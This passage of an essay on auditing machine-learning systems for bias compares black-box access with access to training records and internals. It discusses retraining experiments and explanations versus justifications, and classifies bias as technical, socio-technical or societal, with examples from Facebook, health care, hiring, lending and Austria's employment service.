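Cen and Alur argue that auditors most need the ability to query the trained model. Other materials can't replace it, because the same training data can yield many different models. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. Access to the model's parameters would also let an auditor inspect every component.

Cen and Alur call black-box access "minimally necessary" and say it isn't always sufficient. That doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, but the two papers differ over how much more access to ask for. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because regulators need audits they can repeat across many systems without redesigning them each time. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit is supposed to provide a high level of scrutiny.

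An example from Facebook shows what auditors can miss if they only query a system. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider might have noticed that emotional posts were spreading, but an auditor would have needed the training procedure to learn that somebody had chosen a factor of five and to ask why.

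In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its planned AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is fairly plausible for performance, since people generally have to run a model to find out what it does, but it doesn't justify withholding the records that show why a developer built the model as it did. The need for secrecy isn't a decisive reason either, because auditors could work at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the parameters.

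Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a statistical test in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. Suppose a lender's model approves 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 370 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from group B. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 7.3. If the law presumes that the lender treats the groups equally, the auditor has failed to prove otherwise. If the law requires the lender to prove that the gap is below 5 points, the lender has failed. The model is the same in both cases, and explaining it would not settle who should bear the burden of proof.

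### Finding the cause without reading the model

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) directly challenge the idea that diagnosis requires an interpretable model. They accept that nobody can tell what a learned model will do by reading its code. But they argue that investigators can still trace a disparity to its source, because every such model comes from a few human choices that somebody can write down: the outcome to predict, the inputs to use and the examples to learn from. Investigators can examine these choices and experiment with the resulting model.

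In a hypothetical case, an employer's model recommends 40% of men and 28% of women for sales jobs. An investigator retrains it several times, each time adding one change and keeping the earlier ones. The share of men recommended stays at 40% throughout.

| Version of the model | Women recommended | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, which predicts total yearly sales | 28% | 12 |
| Predicts sales per hour worked | 33% | 7 |
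| Also uses the results of a sales test | 36% | 4 |
| Also uses a better training procedure | 37% | 3 |

The choice of outcome accounts for 5 of the 12 points, the missing test results for 3 and the training procedure for 1. The remaining 3 points may reflect a real difference in sales per hour. The investigator has learned which changes would help without looking at the model's parameters.

The figures depend on the order of the changes, since a sales test might matter more or less if the model still predicted total sales. A more serious problem is that the last 3 points are ambiguous. If managers gave women worse territories, the sales records already contain discrimination, and retraining on them won't reveal it. Kleinberg and colleagues say this approach can attribute any observed disparity either to a component of the design or to disadvantages outside it. That seems too confident, because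 separating the two can require information missing from the company's files.

The approach also depends on access to the algorithm's components. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their argument therefore supports keeping records and running experiments, but it doesn't support developers who want to disclose only outputs.

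### How a decision was reached and whether it was right

An explanation of how a model reached a decision doesn't show that the decision was correct. In the health-care case, an accurate explanation of a patient's score would have described how the model used last year's insurance claims to predict next year's costs. This could have satisfied a reader, who would have seen the fault only by also knowing that hospitals wanted to help the sickest patients and that Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. The same model might have been a good choice for a hospital that only wanted to plan its budget.

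Krishnan makes a similar point with a comparison that Pedeferri reports. If we ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe how their neurons fired, they have told us what caused the answer but given us no reason to accept it.

An explanation can also make a good decision look bad. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that uses teachers' recommendation letters, where some teachers underrate students of one race. A model that receives each applicant's race can learn that these students earn better grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions accordingly. An explanation tool would report that race influenced the scores. Someone who stopped there might delete race from the model and restore the teachers' bias. (US law may restrict such a use of race, whatever its effect.)

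A developer needs to know what causes a model's decisions as well as whether they are justified, because she has to change something, and a convincing argument for or against a particular decision doesn't tell her what. When doctors objected to a low predicted risk for asthma patients, their medical knowledge supplied the standard and the graph showed which part of the model to edit. In the health-care case, the standard was illness and the part to change was the label. In both cases, the developer needed to know what would count as correct and which part of the system caused the error. That part may lie in the training data, so identifying it isn't the same as understanding the model's inner workings.

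A justification can mislead someone who has been turned down. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan tests, one model gave conflicting reasons to two applicants with the same debt-to-income ratio, and either reason might persuade an applicant who saw only her own letter. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) similarly objects that a legal right to individual explanations sidesteps the question of how a system treats groups. Finding uneven treatment requires comparing many decisions, which an individual applicant can't do.

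How a decision was reached can still matter to the person it affects. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a hypothetical rejection letter that names the three most influential facts about a job applicant: less than three years' experience in the technology sector, attendance at an all-female college and no experience with the programming language Java. The lack of experience might well justify the rejection, but the college could support a claim of sex discrimination, since under European law such evidence may help shift the burden of proof to the employer. A letter that mentioned only the applicant's lack of experience would have hidden this evidence.

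The letter works only if it is honest and the proxy is obvious. In a second example, a bank gives the lack of a real-estate loan as one of its reasons for refusing credit. That reason looks neutral, and an applicant would recognise it as a possible proxy for sex only if she knew that past discrimination left women with less property. The explanation doesn't include that fact.

### When the unfairness lies outside the system

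Fahimi and colleagues use these two examples to separate faults that a developer can fix from inequalities that need political action. They borrow a classification from the mathematician Paola Lopez. The first step is to check whether the data systematically misrepresent what they are supposed to measure. If they do, the next step is to determine whether social inequality caused the error. Lopez applied this classification to a model that Austria's public employment service designed to predict who would find work.

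| Kind of bias | Example from the Austrian model | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: the data are wrong for reasons unrelated to inequality | Data from before the COVID-19 pandemic predict chances of finding work after it | Collect newer data |
| Socio-technical: the data are wrong because of inequality | The data record only two genders, although Austrian law recognises others | Change the categories |
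| Societal: the data are accurate and the society they describe is unequal | Women, older people and citizens of countries outside the EU have lower chances of finding work | Change labour-market or social policy |

Distinguishing bias that reflects society from bias caused by developers' choices stops developers from promising too much, since better training can't give women more property or make employers hire older people. It also stops a company from blaming society for bias that the company caused by using the wrong label.

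Even when a prediction is accurate, a developer or an agency can still fix part of the problem. The Austrian service planned to support only people whose estimated chance of finding work was between 25% and 66%. The model lowered its estimate for women. If this took a woman from 27% to 24%, she would lose her support because the labour market was already harder for her. The service could have used the same estimates to give the most help to those with the lowest chances. It could have made that change to the system's rules without waiting for society to become more equal.

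The classification is also harder to apply than the table suggests. Fahimi and colleagues treat the missing real-estate loan as an accurate sign of financial reliability, so they classify the bias as societal. The bank would have to check whether the sign is accurate. If women without property repay as reliably as men who own some, the model is misjudging them, and the bank should look for a better measure of reliability. The explanation alone can't distinguish the two cases, but repayment records might.

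Bias that comes from an unequal society rarely has a single cause. Suppose lenders avoided a district for decades. Families there couldn't buy homes, so they had less to pass on to their children and less to fall back on when they lost a job. More of them default today, and a model learns to penalise applicants from that postcode. Each step contributed to the bias, including the bank's decision to use postcodes, and every new refusal adds to the disadvantage. A developer can remove the postcode without knowing the full history, but she needs some of it to understand that an accurate prediction may help preserve the conditions that make it accurate, and to raise the problem with people who can do more than retrain a model.

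### What counts as an explanation?

Kroll argues that no software system is wholly inscrutable. People can understand a system through its purpose and design, or through its inputs, outputs and effects. He considers careful validation more important than a detailed account of the mechanism. If nobody can say what a system is for or why it is suitable, he calls that malpractice by the people who deployed it.

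On this view, the health-care model was thoroughly understandable. Krishnan could say the researchers repaired it without interpretability, while someone who insists on explanation could say they repaired it by explaining the bias. The two would agree about everything the researchers did and disagree only about whether to call knowledge of a training target an explanation.

Other disagreements are about facts. Kroll describes a credit model that learns to score people by the quality of their clothes, which may go with a high income but don't make anyone creditworthy. He says that validation should lead a lender to reject such a model, but someone first has to discover that it relies on clothes. If the model's input is a table of named features, the column headings may be enough to show this. If the model's input is video interviews, the lender must think of clothing and test for it, or hope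 that a tool for examining the model reveals it. Experiments can settle which method finds more of these faults, and the answer may change as the tools improve.

The needs of the people involved also differ, as the table shows.

| Person | What they need to find out | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which change will remove the fault and keep it from returning | Origins of the data and labels, the training target, retraining experiments, and internals if she wants to edit the trained model |
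| Company that rents a model | Whether its own use of the model treats groups unfairly | Matched tests on realistic requests, and records of outcomes |
| Outside auditor | Whether the system meets a standard and the developer's claims are true | Queries to the system in use, then development records |
| Affected person | Whether the decision was wrong and how to challenge it | The reasons and data used in her case, and comparisons that somebody else has made across many cases |

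Developers most need to know whether deeper access leads to better repairs. The experiments with planted biases mostly measured whether an auditor could name the fault, which comes before repairing it. In a more informative experiment, researchers would give several teams the same biased models. Some teams could only query the models, while others could also use the training records, the internals or both. Each team would repair its models, and the researchers would then retrain them on new data and count how many of the biases came back.
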